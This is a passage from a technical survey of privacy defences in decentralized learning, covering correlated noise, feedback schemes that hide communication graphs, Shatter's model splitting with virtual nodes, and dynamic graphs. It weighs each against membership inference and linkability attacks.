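Keeping the same neighbours undermines this protection. Each honest node whose messages the attacker does not see adds one way for values to shift between nodes without changing what the attacker observes, and repeating a message over the same links adds no more. With h honest nodes, the proof needs h − 1 such ways, but at most h − 2 remain if the attacker sees every message from two honest nodes. On a fixed ring, this happens when one curious node has two honest neighbours. The guarantee then no longer applies, though an attack would not necessarily succeed. DECOR can protect nodes on the same ring because its seeds stay hidden after the initial exchange.

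When nodes choose new recipients at random, the condition is easy to meet. In simulations with up to 5,000 nodes, half of them colluding, slightly more than 15 messages per node were enough in all 100,000 runs. In another test, Sabater and colleagues compared INCA with two protocols that cancel noise between pairs of nodes, with 5 to 20 percent of 200 nodes dropping out permanently. INCA had the lowest error throughout. GOPA, one of the other two, came close only when a single node disappeared during the phase in which nodes remove noise shared with lost partners.

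These tests averaged single numbers and did not train models. Training would need a new set of averaging steps in every round, much as in Muffliato. Removing the previous round's noise during ordinary training is not a substitute. Bellet and colleagues tested this method, AntiPGD, on house-price data against an attacker who sees every message, and it performed worse than independent noise.

### The noise can reveal the links

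None of the papers introducing DECOR, Zip-DL or INCA tests whether an attacker can infer the communication graph, so the following is a calculation, not an experimental result.

DECOR appears to make the graph easier to infer, because linked nodes add opposite noise while unlinked nodes' noise is unrelated. Suppose every node has six neighbours, and a curious node wants to know whether two of its own neighbours are linked. In the first round, it can subtract the common starting model and the noise it shares with each neighbour. What remains is mostly noise, with a correlation of about −0.2 if the two are linked and about zero if they are not. In a model with 90,000 parameters, chance would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.003 in either direction, so a single round should be enough to tell whether they are linked.

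Zip-DL leaves a much fainter trace, because different nodes draw their noise independently. A link shows up only after averaging, since the noise a node keeps and the noise it sends to a neighbour tend to have opposite signs. In the next round's messages, the resulting correlation between linked nodes is about −0.006, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a model of that size. But the ordinary similarity between linked nodes' models remains. Independent noise lowers the similarity of all pairs by roughly the same factor, so linked pairs could still stand out in a large model.

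CorN-DSGD exposes the graph more directly, because either one node must know the whole mixing matrix W to calculate every node's noise, or all nodes must agree on W before training starts.

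## Noise and control signals designed to hide the graph

The noise schemes described so far protect training records, and some of them make links easier to find. Fewer schemes try to hide the communication graph itself. Another reason to hide it is that an attacker who knows the graph can tell which nodes to take over. In the simulations of *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023), such an attacker corrupts the pivotal nodes first. Yu and colleagues' attack on secure aggregation also relies on colluding nodes that know the mixing matrix W.

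### Fewer passes, uneven data and noise

Feng and colleagues tried three mitigations against their own attack. One was to train for 3 passes over the local data per round instead of 10. This is sensible because longer training between exchanges also increases membership leakage, but it requires more communication. If a model needs 300 passes in total, nodes that make 10 per round finish in 30 rounds, while nodes that make 3 need 100, so a curious neighbour receives 100 models instead of 30.

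Another defence, suggested by Feng and colleagues, is to make the data more uneven across nodes, so that differences between models reflect the data as well as the links. They also say that this can help models generalize. This is poor advice. A hospital does not choose its patients, so it could only make its data more uneven by discarding records or trading them with other hospitals, and federated learning is meant to avoid such trading. Uneven data also makes each model more specific to its own node's records, so a linkability attack can match models to nodes more easily, and the mix of diagnoses at a hospital becomes easier to guess. Uneven data usually slows training too.

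Feng and colleagues tested the third mitigation, differential privacy, on random graphs in which each pair of nodes had a 50 percent chance of being linked. The last column of the table gives the score for guessing that every pair is linked.

| Nodes | Linked pairs | Attack's F1 without noise | Attack's F1 with noise | F1 for calling every pair linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 of 45 | 0.889 | 0.687 | 0.676 |
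| 20 | 87 of 190 | 0.824 | 0.637 | 0.628 |

With noise, the attack scores almost the same as a blind guess, but that does not prove it has stopped detecting real links. Suppose an attacker facing the 10-node graph names 23 pairs and gets 16 right. Its F1 is 0.70, about the same as the attack's score with noise, but choosing 23 pairs at random would give only about 12 correct links. An AUC would show whether the attack still does better than chance, but Feng and colleagues do not report one for this test. As noted earlier, it is also unclear how they calculate F1. If their score averages the results for linked and unlinked pairs, calling every pair linked would score only about 0.35 on the 10-node graph, and the attack would still be finding a lot despite the noise.

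Neither the paper nor its appendix gives ε, the noise level or the loss of accuracy. Without these figures, the drop in F1 does not show that the method can hide the graph and keep the models useful, because enough noise will hide any graph by eventually destroying the models.

### Noise in networks that average numbers

Control theorists have studied graph hiding more systematically, but in a simpler setting with no training. Each node holds a single number, such as a robot's speed, and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' numbers until all the nodes agree. An outside observer records every node's value at every step and estimates W by least squares.

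Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Topology of Network Systems*, let each node add random noise as it averages:

x(t+1) = W x(t) + θ(t)

Here x(t) lists the nodes' values at step t and θ(t) lists the noise. The observer's error comes from chance correlations between the noise and the values. To measure how quickly it shrinks, Li and colleagues use the ratio

R(T) = √tr(Var[ΘXᵀ]) / tr(E[XXᵀ])

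where X and Θ collect the values and the noise over T steps, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The numerator is the typical size of the chance correlations, and the denominator is the total size of the values. The more slowly R falls as T grows, the longer the graph should stay hidden.

Noise of constant size does badly on both counts. It accumulates, so the nodes' common value drifts without limit, and R falls as 1/T. Li and colleagues therefore let the variance of the noise shrink as 1/(t+1)^α. They conclude that independent noise that never increases can only delay the observer, whatever its size. The delay is longest, by their metric, at

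α = (1 + ln 2) / ln 2 ≈ 2.44

In simulations with seven nodes, the observer's error was largest when α was between 2 and 3, which fits.

The simulations also fit less well in that the error levelled off instead of falling to zero when α was 2.44 or more. Li and colleagues attribute this to the computer's limited precision, but the noise in their own example has a standard deviation of 0.0004, which any computer can handle. The metric is a more likely cause. Its denominator keeps growing because the nodes settle on a nonzero common value, even though values that all agree contain no information about which nodes are linked. An observer could compensate by giving later steps more weight, because the remaining disagreements shrink along with the noise and stay about as informative. The conclusion that independent noise only delays inference is therefore probably right, but for a more capable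 observer than the one simulated.

Independent noise also leaves the nodes with the wrong final value. To fix this, Li and colleagues make each node subtract its previous noise as it adds new noise:

ξ(t) = θ(t) − θ(t−1)

The noise up to any step then sums to the latest θ, which fades. The nodes' values therefore approach those of noise-free averaging, while the observer's error settles at a nonzero constant. The error remains because each value already contains the noise that its node is about to subtract, and the regression attributes part of that subtraction to the averaging weights. In a simulation of 100,000 steps, the error never reached zero for any α. AntiPGD uses the same noise, which protected training records less well than independent noise did.

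The protection depends on the observer using ordinary regression. The noise at step t consists of θ(t) and θ(t−1), and neither has yet entered x(t−1). If the observer multiplies each value by the value two steps earlier and averages over time, the noise drops out:

average of x(t+1)x(t−1)ᵀ ≈ W · average of x(t)x(t−1)ᵀ

The observer can calculate both averages and solve for W from them. *Preserving Topology Privacy of Network Systems by Feedback* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this estimator against the cancelling noise on a network of eight nodes, and its error slowly decayed towards zero. Noise that defeats one estimator may therefore give little protection against another.

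### Feedback instead of noise

Feedback needs no randomness. Each node adds a correction that it calculates from its own value and its neighbours' values, so the network behaves as if it had a different mixing matrix:

x(t+1) = (W + K) x(t)

Li and colleagues (2025) call an inference accurate if the regression has exactly one solution and that solution is W. With n nodes, the solution is unique only if the recorded values include n linearly independent columns. A defence can therefore leave the regression with more than one solution or make its only solution differ from W.

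Adding K to the weight matrix W should not change the final value the nodes reach. This requires every row of K to sum to zero and πᵀK to be zero, where π lists each node's share in the final value. Every eigenvalue of W + K except the one equal to 1 must also be below 1 in absolute value. K can have non-zero entries only where links exist, because otherwise nodes would need new connections. A suitable K exists whenever W has more non-zero weights than there are independent equations. With n nodes, there are at most 2n − 1 such equations. The four-node ring, for example, has 12 non-zero weights and at most 7 equations.

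Ambiguity is hard to achieve. Li and colleagues prove that some K can always produce it by choosing K so that each step multiplies the starting values by a constant β. But their formula for β always gives 1, because πᵀW = πᵀ. The nodes therefore keep their starting values, and the graph stays hidden because no averaging takes place. They acknowledge that this construction ignores the requirements to converge and to use only existing links.

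Their practical design makes the answer wrong instead. It sets K = −α(I − W), which gives

W + K = (1 + α)W − αI

Each node needs only its own row of W to apply this. If r is the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues of W, any positive α below (1 − r)/(1 + r) preserves the final value. On the four-node ring, r is 1/3, so α must be below 0.5. With α = 0.4:

| Matrix | Weight on itself | Weight on each neighbour | Weight on the opposite node | Most disagreement left after one step |
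|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 33% |
| W + K | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0 | 87% |

An observer who solves for the weights gets the bottom row. The nonzero weights are wrong, but the zeros are in the right places, so the observer still learns every link. An observer who knows α can also undo the change by adding 0.4 to the node's weight on itself and then dividing every weight by 1.4. The change also makes averaging much slower.

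Li and colleagues simulated this design on a network of six nodes. The error in the inferred weights rose with α, and the nodes took longer to agree. An index of how well the inferred links matched the real ones stayed at or near its maximum, so the pattern of links could still be inferred. Every pair of nodes in this network was linked, so the simulation could not show whether the design hides the absence of a link.

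### Hiding links on a budget

The 2026 paper acknowledges that an observer of the earlier design can recover all the weights between different nodes up to a common factor, and it offers two improvements.

One defence applies when the observer cannot see every node. If the observer sees neither node 2 nor node 3, and K makes every node give these two equal weights, the observer sees only the effect of their sum, and several different matrices fit the same record. El Mrini and colleagues found the same kind of protection in graphs where two nodes happen to have equal weights. The theorem that a suitable K always exists assumes that W already erases some pattern of values that the observer cannot see. Under that assumption, the original network was already ambiguous and did not need the defence. In other cases, the designer has to check whether a suitable K exists by testing whether a system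 of linear equations and inequalities has a solution.

The other improvement works even if the observer sees everything, and nodes can carry it out without a central planner. Each node may change its row of W as long as the absolute changes sum to less than a budget τ. Dropping a link of weight 0.1 uses 0.2 of the budget, because the node has to move that 0.1 to its remaining weights. A node with a budget of 0.4 that drops such a link has 0.2 left for distorting the others.

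If nodes dropped their weakest links freely, the network might become disconnected. To prevent this, each node draws a random number, and for n − 1 steps the nodes pass on the largest number they have seen. The node that drew the largest number becomes the root. Every other node must keep its link to a neighbour closest to the root, and the root must keep some weight on itself and on one neighbour. Within these limits, each node drops as many links as its budget allows, starting with the weakest.

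In the eight-node simulation, a budget of 2 left every node except the root with a single link. The observer's error stayed level however long it watched, whereas under the noise-based methods the error slowly fell. The nodes' values started between −84 and 60 and ended within 0.05 of those that ordinary averaging produced.

These results depend heavily on the steps before the feedback begins, when the nodes average with the true W while finding the root. Those steps give an observer n − 1 equations for the n unknown weights in each row, and the rule that each row sums to one supplies the last. An observer who knows when the feedback starts could therefore usually solve for W exactly. The paper avoids this by assuming that the observer knows nothing about the design or the network, and leaves better-informed observers to future work.

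The final values change so little partly because the nodes nearly agree during the early steps, before the links disappear. Once the links are gone, with a large budget, only the nodes on a loop through the root can influence the others.

Feedback can hide the original W, but the observer still correctly infers W + K, which describes how influence flows through the network once feedback is applied. Hiding W has some value, because W might reveal old partnerships between hospitals. An attacker choosing where to insert a corrupted model, however, needs W + K.

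### From averaging to training

All these results assume linear dynamics in which noise is the only new input to the network. In decentralized training, every node also adds a local update in every round. The designs protect a fixed final value, but in training the updates keep changing that value.

The difference between averaging and training matters most for defences that fade or start late. In an averaging network, the nodes soon agree, and a little noise or feedback can cover the small differences that remain. Training keeps creating differences that reveal links, so the noise would have to continue and would keep reducing accuracy. The budget design would do more damage, because updates from nodes outside the root's loop would stop reaching the rest of the network. A hospital outside the loop could go on training without contributing anything to the common model.

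Large models also make the graph harder to hide. The graph can be ambiguous only if there are fewer independent columns than nodes, but a model supplies one column per parameter, so a single round of training can provide far more independent columns than there are nodes. No choice of K can then make the graph ambiguous to an observer who sees every model before and after averaging. The unknown local updates still interfere with the regression, but they would do so even without a defence.

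Slower averaging could also harm the records, because models that lean more towards their own node's data leak more about membership.

None of these papers runs the experiment needed to show that such a design works for training. That experiment would train a neural network with the altered weights or the cancelling noise and compare its accuracy with that of plain D-PSGD after the same number of rounds. The attacker would know the design and try several estimators, including the comparison of models that Feng and colleagues use. The attack would be scored by its AUC for finding links, since an inferred matrix can have large errors in its weights and still show every link correctly. The control papers consider only outside observers, so the experiment would also need a curious node, which sees only its neighbours' models but already knows the protocol and its own row of W.

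## Splitting models and hiding which node sent each piece

Unlike noise and feedback, Shatter, the noiseless defence that Biswas and colleagues compared with Muffliato, does not change the numbers that a node sends. Nodes cut their models into pieces and send the pieces under different names, so a recipient rarely gets a whole model and does not know whose piece it holds. *Beyond Noise* (2024) first described the method.

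### One round of Shatter

Each node runs k helper processes called virtual nodes. A virtual node has its own name on the network, and only its owner should know whom it works for. After local training, a round has four steps:

1. The node cuts its model into k pieces that have no parameters in common.
2. It gives one piece to each of its virtual nodes.
3. A coordinator links the virtual nodes of all participants in a new random graph, in which each has r neighbours. Every virtual node sends its piece to those neighbours.
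4. The virtual nodes pass the pieces they receive back to their owner, which averages each parameter over its own value and the copies that arrived.

Suppose k and r are both 2, and node 1's model after training is (9, 4, 0, 2). One virtual node sends (9, 4) and the other sends (0, 2). Node 1 receives four pieces: (3, 1) for the first two positions, and (6, 2), (3, 5) and (3, 3) for the last two. It averages these with its own values position by position and gets (6, 2.5, 3, 3). It cannot tell whether (3, 1) and (6, 2) are two halves of the same model.

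Splitting the model keeps a recipient from loading the victim's full model and testing records on it. The virtual nodes hide who sent each piece and which pieces belong together. Redrawing the graph keeps a curious node from having the same virtual nodes as neighbours in every round.

Relaying adds traffic. In plain D-PSGD, a node with r neighbours sends r messages, each containing a whole model. The table gives the same count for one Shatter node and its virtual nodes.

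| Stage | Messages | Data, in whole models | With k = r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node to its virtual nodes | k | 1 | 8 messages, 1 model |
| Between virtual nodes | kr | r | 64 messages, 8 models |
| Virtual nodes back to their owner | kr | r | 64 messages, 8 models |
| Total | k + 2kr | 1 + 2r | 136 messages, 17 models |
| Plain D-PSGD | r | r | 8 messages, 8 models |

The totals are 2 + 1/r times the data and 2k + k/r times the messages in the last row. With k = r = 8, that is 2.125 times the data and 17 times the messages. Splitting the model into more pieces increases the number of messages but not the amount of data. With 16 pieces and 6 neighbours, a node and its helpers send 208 messages per round instead of 6.

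A node could avoid most of this by running its virtual nodes on its own machine, so that the first and last stages don't use the network. But every piece would then leave from the owner's network address, so the virtual nodes' separate names would hide little.

### Why cutting can help the model

Sending less of the model to reduce leakage works badly because it lowers accuracy. When Biswas and colleagues had each node send only one piece of its model, accuracy fell by 16.9 points. Sending all the pieces restored it. In the main test on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose as the pieces got smaller, from 51.7 percent with whole models to 55.3 percent with 16 pieces.

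Biswas, Frey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mosaic Learning* how such a gain can arise. If a node has three neighbours and each sends a whole model, it receives data from three nodes. If each node instead cuts its model into three pieces and sends each piece to three different nodes, a node can receive the same amount of data from nine. This can help because parameters within one model are correlated, so getting all of them from one source is partly redundant.

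They compared this with epidemic learning, in which nodes send whole models over a graph that changes every round. Splitting the model raised accuracy by up to 12 points with very uneven data and made no difference with even data. The general proof, however, shows only that splitting does not worsen the worst-case speed of training. The faster agreement between nodes appears in a simplified problem where all nodes have the same quadratic loss, with simulations of 50 nodes and 16 parameters.

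Mosaic Learning has no virtual nodes and sends no more data than ordinary training. So Shatter's accuracy gain probably comes from splitting models, and its doubled traffic from hiding which node sent each piece.

### What the attacks achieved

Biswas and colleagues ran the main test with 100 nodes, uneven CIFAR-10 data and six neighbours per virtual node. They also trained a film recommendation model and, on 50 nodes, a tweet classifier.

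| CIFAR-10, 100 nodes | Whole models (k = 1) | 16 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, median AUC | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Linkability attack, success | 36.5% | 2.5% (median) |
| Test accuracy | 51.7% | 55.3% |

A random guess at the sender would succeed about 1 percent of the time, so the linkability attack is close to useless when models are split into 16 pieces. Splitting adds protection beyond removing the sender's name, because whole models without names were still traced to their owners more than a third of the time.

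The paper's abstract calls the attacks "infeasible" with 16 virtual nodes per node. That is too strong for membership inference, because an attack with an AUC of 0.58 may still have exposed some members with certainty, and a median does not show how the worst-affected nodes fared. The canary tests that Aerni and colleagues recommend would show whether Shatter protects unusual records as well as typical ones.

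An attacker that receives a piece of a model must fill in the missing parameters before it can compute a loss, and its score depends on how well it does so. If it receives one piece in sixteen and fills the gaps with its own parameters, it is mostly testing its own model. A low AUC could mean that the piece reveals little or that the attacker used it badly.

### Splitting without virtual nodes

Virtual nodes account for most of the extra traffic. Two theses from Delft University of Technology tested on a small scale whether splitting models would be enough without them.

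Betmezoğlu (2025), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, cut each model into as many pieces as the node had neighbours and sent one piece to each neighbour under the sender's own name. In the static version, a neighbour always got the same piece. In the cyclic version, the pieces rotated, and in the random version, chance decided. The networks had 16 nodes with evenly spread data and trained a small image classifier. These are the CIFAR-10 results when nodes made full passes over their data between exchanges:

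| Pieces | Membership AUC | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole models | 0.897 | 52.6% |
| Static | 0.955 | 37.9% |
| Cyclic | 0.891 | 51.6% |
| Random | 0.948 | 38.3% |

Betmezoğlu concludes that cutting models into pieces makes membership inference easier. This holds for the attack he tested, in which the attackers queried the finished model of a node they had no link to, but the test does not show what a neighbour learns from the piece it receives. With static or random pieces, each node's model mixes less with the others and fits its own records more closely, which lowers accuracy and raises the attack's AUC. Shatter likewise lost 16.9 points when nodes sent a single piece. It is odd that random pieces did no better than static ones, because over many rounds they should spread every parameter over every link, much as cyclic pieces do.

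The linkability results are more useful. The attacker put each piece into its own model and compared losses on its neighbours' data as usual. Betmezoğlu improved on this by using the fact that each neighbour sends exactly one piece. Suppose piece A has a loss of 0.5 on node 1's data and 0.6 on node 2's, and piece B has 0.3 and 0.7. Choosing the lowest loss for each piece would assign both to node 1, which is impossible. The attacker instead compares the two possible pairings and picks the one with the lower total loss, which assigns A to node 2 and B to node 1.

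This matching beat the simpler attack throughout. When nodes made full passes over their data, it identified the senders of whole models almost every time. Static and random pieces usually lowered its success, while cyclic pieces often hid senders no better than whole models did. On CIFAR-10 with full passes, the attack worked almost as well when the attacker had only a random tenth of each neighbour's dataset.

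Tomassen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Privacy Amplification in Decentralized Learning*, studied nodes with different numbers of neighbours. As in Betmezoğlu's tests, each node split its model into one piece per neighbour. The attacker filled in the missing pieces with its own parameters and ran a loss test on CIFAR-100 images. Without a defence, the attack's AUC was about 0.97 to 0.99 on every kind of graph. Splitting the model lowered it to 0.61 on a fully connected graph.

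The protection was much worse for nodes with few neighbours because each neighbour received a larger share of the model. A node with 20 neighbours sends each of them a twentieth of its model, while an outer node of a star sends its whole model to the hub. Cutting every model into the same fixed number of pieces, and sending all neighbours the same selection, protected nodes more evenly and was often at least as good overall.

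Tomassen's own proposal, ChunkDP, keeps one piece per neighbour and adds noise during training, with more noise for nodes that have fewer neighbours. It held the AUC to about 0.53 and recovered some of the accuracy lost with noise alone. Whether it beat a fixed number of pieces depended on how heavily the comparison weighted privacy against accuracy. It has no formal guarantee, and so no combined ε for the whole scheme.

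Both theses tested small models against attackers who did not collude, so they are weak evidence about the size of any effect. They are, however, consistent with the Shatter paper's remark, quoted by Betmezoğlu, that the benefits of cutting models into pieces "diminish without virtualization".

### How much arrives

Biswas and colleagues prove that the expected number of a victim's parameters that another node receives in a round falls as k rises. The fall is small, as the table shows for one curious node and one victim in a random graph of the size used in the CIFAR-10 test, with 100 nodes and r = 6.

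| Pieces | Expected share of the victim's parameters | Chance of receiving at least one piece | Chance of receiving the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 5.90% | 22% | About 1 in 80,000 |
| 16 | 5.86% | 62% | Practically zero |

Splitting the model into more pieces barely changes the share of it that the attacker can expect to receive, because each piece is smaller but the attacker has more chances to receive one. With 16 pieces, the attacker receives something from the victim in most rounds but almost never the whole model. Most of the protection therefore comes from the low chance of receiving the whole model (last column) and from hiding which node sent each piece, and very little from the smaller expected share.

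Biswas and colleagues also bound the attacker's gain in mutual information for models whose parameters follow a Gaussian distribution. A bound of this kind is needed because a piece can reveal information about parameters that the attacker did not receive. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.9, for example, knowing one removes 81 percent of the variance of the other. But the Gaussian assumption describes models in general, while a membership attack exploits the traces that particular records leave in a particular model. The bound is little help in assessing those traces.

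Neither result is a differential privacy guarantee, and neither accounts for what an attacker collects over many rounds. Differential privacy needs randomness in what the recipient sees, but the pieces Shatter sends are exact. If a victim trains on all its records in every round, only the routing is random. An attacker who knows everything except whether one record is in the data can then calculate every piece with and without that record, and can tell from a single received piece whether the record was included, whichever node appears to have sent it.

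By that standard, splitting the model weakens privacy, because it raises the chance of receiving at least one piece in a round from 6 to 62 percent. Few real attackers know as much as the standard assumes, and splitting does help against weaker ones, but Shatter provides no equivalent of ε.

### Putting the pieces back together

Splitting gives less protection over a whole training run. With 16 pieces, a curious node receives any given piece of the victim's model in about 6 percent of rounds. After 100 rounds, it has about a 96 percent chance of having received all 16 pieces at least once. Without splitting, it would have received the whole model about six times. The curious node ends up with nearly as many of the victim's parameters either way, but with splitting it doesn't know which pieces belong together. The defence therefore depends on the node being unable to work that out.

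Shatter splits the model the same way every round. This makes sense if virtual nodes keep their names, because one that always carries the same sixteenth of the model can never reveal more than that sixteenth, whereas one that carried a different piece each round would eventually reveal the whole model under one name.

Fixed cuts also make the pieces easier to compare. An attacker can line up two pieces that cover the same positions number by number, even if they arrived 20 rounds apart under different names. It could subtract the average of the other pieces it received for those positions, which removes much of what the models have in common, and then check which remainders point in similar directions. Remainders from a hospital with an unusual mix of patients would tend to match, because its data pulls its model in a similar direction each round.

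The image classifier had about 11.5 million parameters, so each of 16 pieces has about 700,000. Two unrelated sets of that many random numbers would typically have a correlation of only about 0.001, so even a weak similarity between one node's updates would be clearly detectable if it persisted over time. However, different nodes' updates are not unrelated, so the attacker might group hospitals with similar patients instead of isolating one, which would still reveal something about their data profiles. The published linkability scores come from comparing losses, so they do not show how well comparing updates over time would work.

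Linking pieces that cover different positions is harder, because they share no parameters to compare. The attacker would have to put two pieces into the same model and see whether they fit a candidate's data better together than apart. It can use a version of Betmezoğlu's constraint. Each node sends exactly one piece for each set of positions in a round, so two different pieces for the same positions must come from different nodes.

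There is some direct evidence that pieces carry recognisable traces. *UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) also cuts models into pieces and hides the route each one takes. In its tests, a curious recipient who attacked the pieces' contents could still find traces of the senders. Sending only part of each update and spreading the data more evenly weakened the attack, but a federation of hospitals has little control over how its patients are spread.

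Collusion makes all of this easier. Ten colluding nodes among 100 would receive about 47 percent of every other node's pieces in each round, and for each set of positions they would hold pieces from about half of the network. The more complete this collection is, the more they can narrow down the possible owners by matching pieces to nodes one to one. Biswas and colleagues assume that nodes do not collude, but a small federation is similarly exposed even without collusion, because one curious hospital among ten receives about as large a share as ten colluding nodes among 100.

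The link between a node and its virtual nodes must also stay secret, because anyone who learns it can reassemble the owner's models and knows whose they are. Encryption does not hide it from a network operator, who can see one machine send k messages of equal size at the start of every exchange and receive many more shortly afterwards. Feng, Grübl and colleagues likewise object that Shatter changes what the messages contain but does not hide who contacted whom. Hiding that requires other tools, such as routing messages through several relays.

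The coordinator that draws the graph is a more awkward problem. It has to know the names of all the virtual nodes to connect them. Shatter is meant for networks that admit only verified members, so somebody also has to check that each virtual node belongs to a member. If the coordinator does this by looking up each virtual node's owner, it can identify the sender of every piece that a curious node receives, and a leak of its list of owners would undo the defence for the whole network. A cryptographic credential that proves membership without revealing the member would avoid this, but the hospitals would have to run another protocol.

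## Changing neighbours during training

Part of Shatter's protection comes from redrawing the graph every round, which nodes can also do without splitting up their models. On a fixed graph, a curious neighbour receives a node's model every round, and an attacker can gather evidence about the same links throughout training. On a dynamic graph, whose links change during training, each node's model reaches more recipients, but each recipient gets it less often. Nodes need not send more data than on a fixed graph.

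### Sending models to random recipients

*Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple algorithm of this kind, designed to speed up training rather than to protect privacy. In each round, every node trains its model and sends it to a fresh random set of s other nodes. It then averages its own model with any models it has received, weighting them all equally.

The algorithm has two versions. In EL-Oracle, a central coordinator draws a graph in which every node has exactly s neighbours, and neighbours send each other their models. In EL-Local, each node draws its own s recipients, which need not send anything back. Each node therefore needs a list of other nodes. It can get one before training starts, or use a peer-sampling service, which keeps supplying it with the addresses of some of the others.

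EL-Local does not preserve the average exactly. In the four-node ring, nodes 1 to 4 hold the models 9, 0, 6 and 3. If node 1 sends to node 2, node 2 to node 3, node 3 to node 2, and node 4 to node 1, the new models are 6, 5, 3 and 3, and their mean is 4.25 instead of 4.5. These errors average to zero over the random draws.

In the main test, 96 nodes trained an image classifier for 3,000 rounds on very unevenly spread CIFAR-10 data.

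| Graph | Best test accuracy | Data each node sent to reach 64.32% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 7 neighbours | 64.32% | 7.03 GiB |
| EL-Local, 7 recipients | 66.14% | 4.37 GiB |
| EL-Oracle, 7 neighbours | 66.56% | 4.12 GiB |
| Complete | 68.67% | 30.54 GiB |

Redrawing the links closed about half the gap between the fixed graph and the complete graph, but made almost no difference when the data was evenly spread.

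### How fast models mix

The gain comes from faster mixing, which the eigenvalues of the mixing matrix W describe. On the four-node ring, each averaging step cuts the disagreement to a third. For example, the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (1/3, 0, −1/3, 0), so 1/3 is an eigenvalue of W.

The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all nodes agree. The second-largest, λ₂, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly, provided that no negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value. A smaller λ₂ therefore means faster mixing. For a ring of n nodes with equal weights,

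λ₂ = 1/3 + (2/3) · cos(2π/n)

This gives 1/3 for four nodes and 0.873 for ten. On a complete graph where every weight is 1/n, λ₂ is 0, because every node has the overall average after one step.

On a dynamic graph, λ₂ for each round separately can be misleading. Suppose four nodes holding 9, 0, 6 and 3 average in pairs, node 1 with node 3 and node 2 with node 4. They now hold 7.5, 1.5, 7.5 and 1.5, and repeating the same pairing changes nothing, so λ₂ is 1. If node 1 instead averages with node 2 in the next round, and node 3 with node 4, all four reach 4.5. The second pairing also has a λ₂ of 1, but using the two in sequence brings any four starting values to their average in two rounds.

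De Vos and colleagues prove that one round on a freshly drawn EL-Oracle graph multiplies the expected squared disagreement by

(1/(s + 1)) · (1 − s/(n − 1))

Reshuffling the nodes around a ring before every round is the case s = 2. With 150 nodes, the factor for the squared disagreement is 0.33, so the disagreement itself typically shrinks to 0.57 (the square root of 0.33) of its previous value.

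| Graph | Disagreement left after one round | Rounds until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring of 10 | 87% | 34 |
| Fixed ring of 150 | 99.94% | About 7,900 |
| Ring of 150, reshuffled every round | 57% | 9 |
| Complete graph | 0% | 1 |

The figures for the fixed rings describe the slowest-fading disagreement, and all the figures leave out local training.

### Membership attacks on fixed and changing graphs

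Faster mixing should also reduce membership leakage, because each node's model is then less biased towards that node's own data. *Defending with Dynamicity* (2023), a report hosted by EPFL, proposed random communication as a defence against membership inference and gradient inversion. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test.

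Their nodes do not work in step. Each wakes up about once per round, at its own interval, and follows one of two protocols:

- In Base Gossip, a waking node sends its model to one randomly chosen neighbour. The recipient immediately averages that model with its own and trains on its own data.
- In Send-All-Merge-Once (SAMO), a node stores the models it receives. When it wakes, it averages them all with its own, trains, and sends the result to all its neighbours. This mixes better but requires more communication.

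PeerSwap changes the graph during training. When a node wakes, it swaps places with a random neighbour and takes over that neighbour's links. For example, if node 2 swaps with node 3 on the ring 1–2–3–4, the order becomes 1–3–2–4, and node 2's neighbours change from nodes 1 and 3 to nodes 3 and 4.

Touat and colleagues used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and Purchase-100 (customers' shopping records). They simulated 150 nodes, or 60 for CIFAR-100, with 2, 5, 10 or 25 neighbours each. Their attacker sees every node's model at regular intervals and applies a label-informed entropy test like that of Pasquini and colleagues, with the best possible threshold for each node. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four datasets, averaged over nodes. Guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50 percent.

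| Protocol and graph | Best test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Gossip, 5 neighbours | 29.9–82.6% | 63.5–94.1% | 3.7–15.7% |
| SAMO, 5 neighbours | 35.4–88.4% | 62.7–92.9% | 3.7–16.1% |
| SAMO, 2 neighbours, fixed | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| SAMO, 2 neighbours, changing | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

SAMO produced more accurate models than Base Gossip with about the same leakage. Changing the graph improved accuracy and weakened the attack, but even on the changing graph, the attack was correct up to 94.6 percent of the time. Mixing brings the model a node starts training from closer to everyone else's, but the node still trains just before it sends, so it sends its latest update before that update has been mixed with other models.

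A changing graph has the largest advantage over a fixed one when each node has two neighbours, because a fixed ring mixes so slowly. On CIFAR-10, the advantage shrank as the number of neighbours grew. A changing graph with 10 neighbours did about as well as a fixed one with 25, with each node sending 40% as many models. Touat and colleagues therefore recommend changing graphs with a moderate number of neighbours, especially for large, sparse networks.

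They attribute the results to mixing. In simulations without training, they multiplied the mixing matrices of successive rounds and found that λ₂ of the product fell much faster on changing graphs. The simulation somewhat favours changing graphs, because it reshuffles all the nodes in every round, whereas PeerSwap moves a node only one link at a time. The theorem they apply also requires a symmetric matrix, which the product generally is not, so its second-largest singular value would be a safer measure than λ₂. Neither problem is likely to reverse the ranking.

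Changing neighbours reduced leakage less for the most exposed records than on average. Touat and colleagues followed the recommendation of Aerni and colleagues and planted mislabelled records, called canaries, in the training data. They used 1,500 for Purchase-100 and 600 for each of the other datasets. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the attack found up to 100 percent of the canaries. A changing graph lowered the attack's peak success considerably on Purchase-100 but only marginally on most of the other datasets. A hospital could therefore reduce its average leakage by changing neighbours and still expose a patient with an unusual scan.

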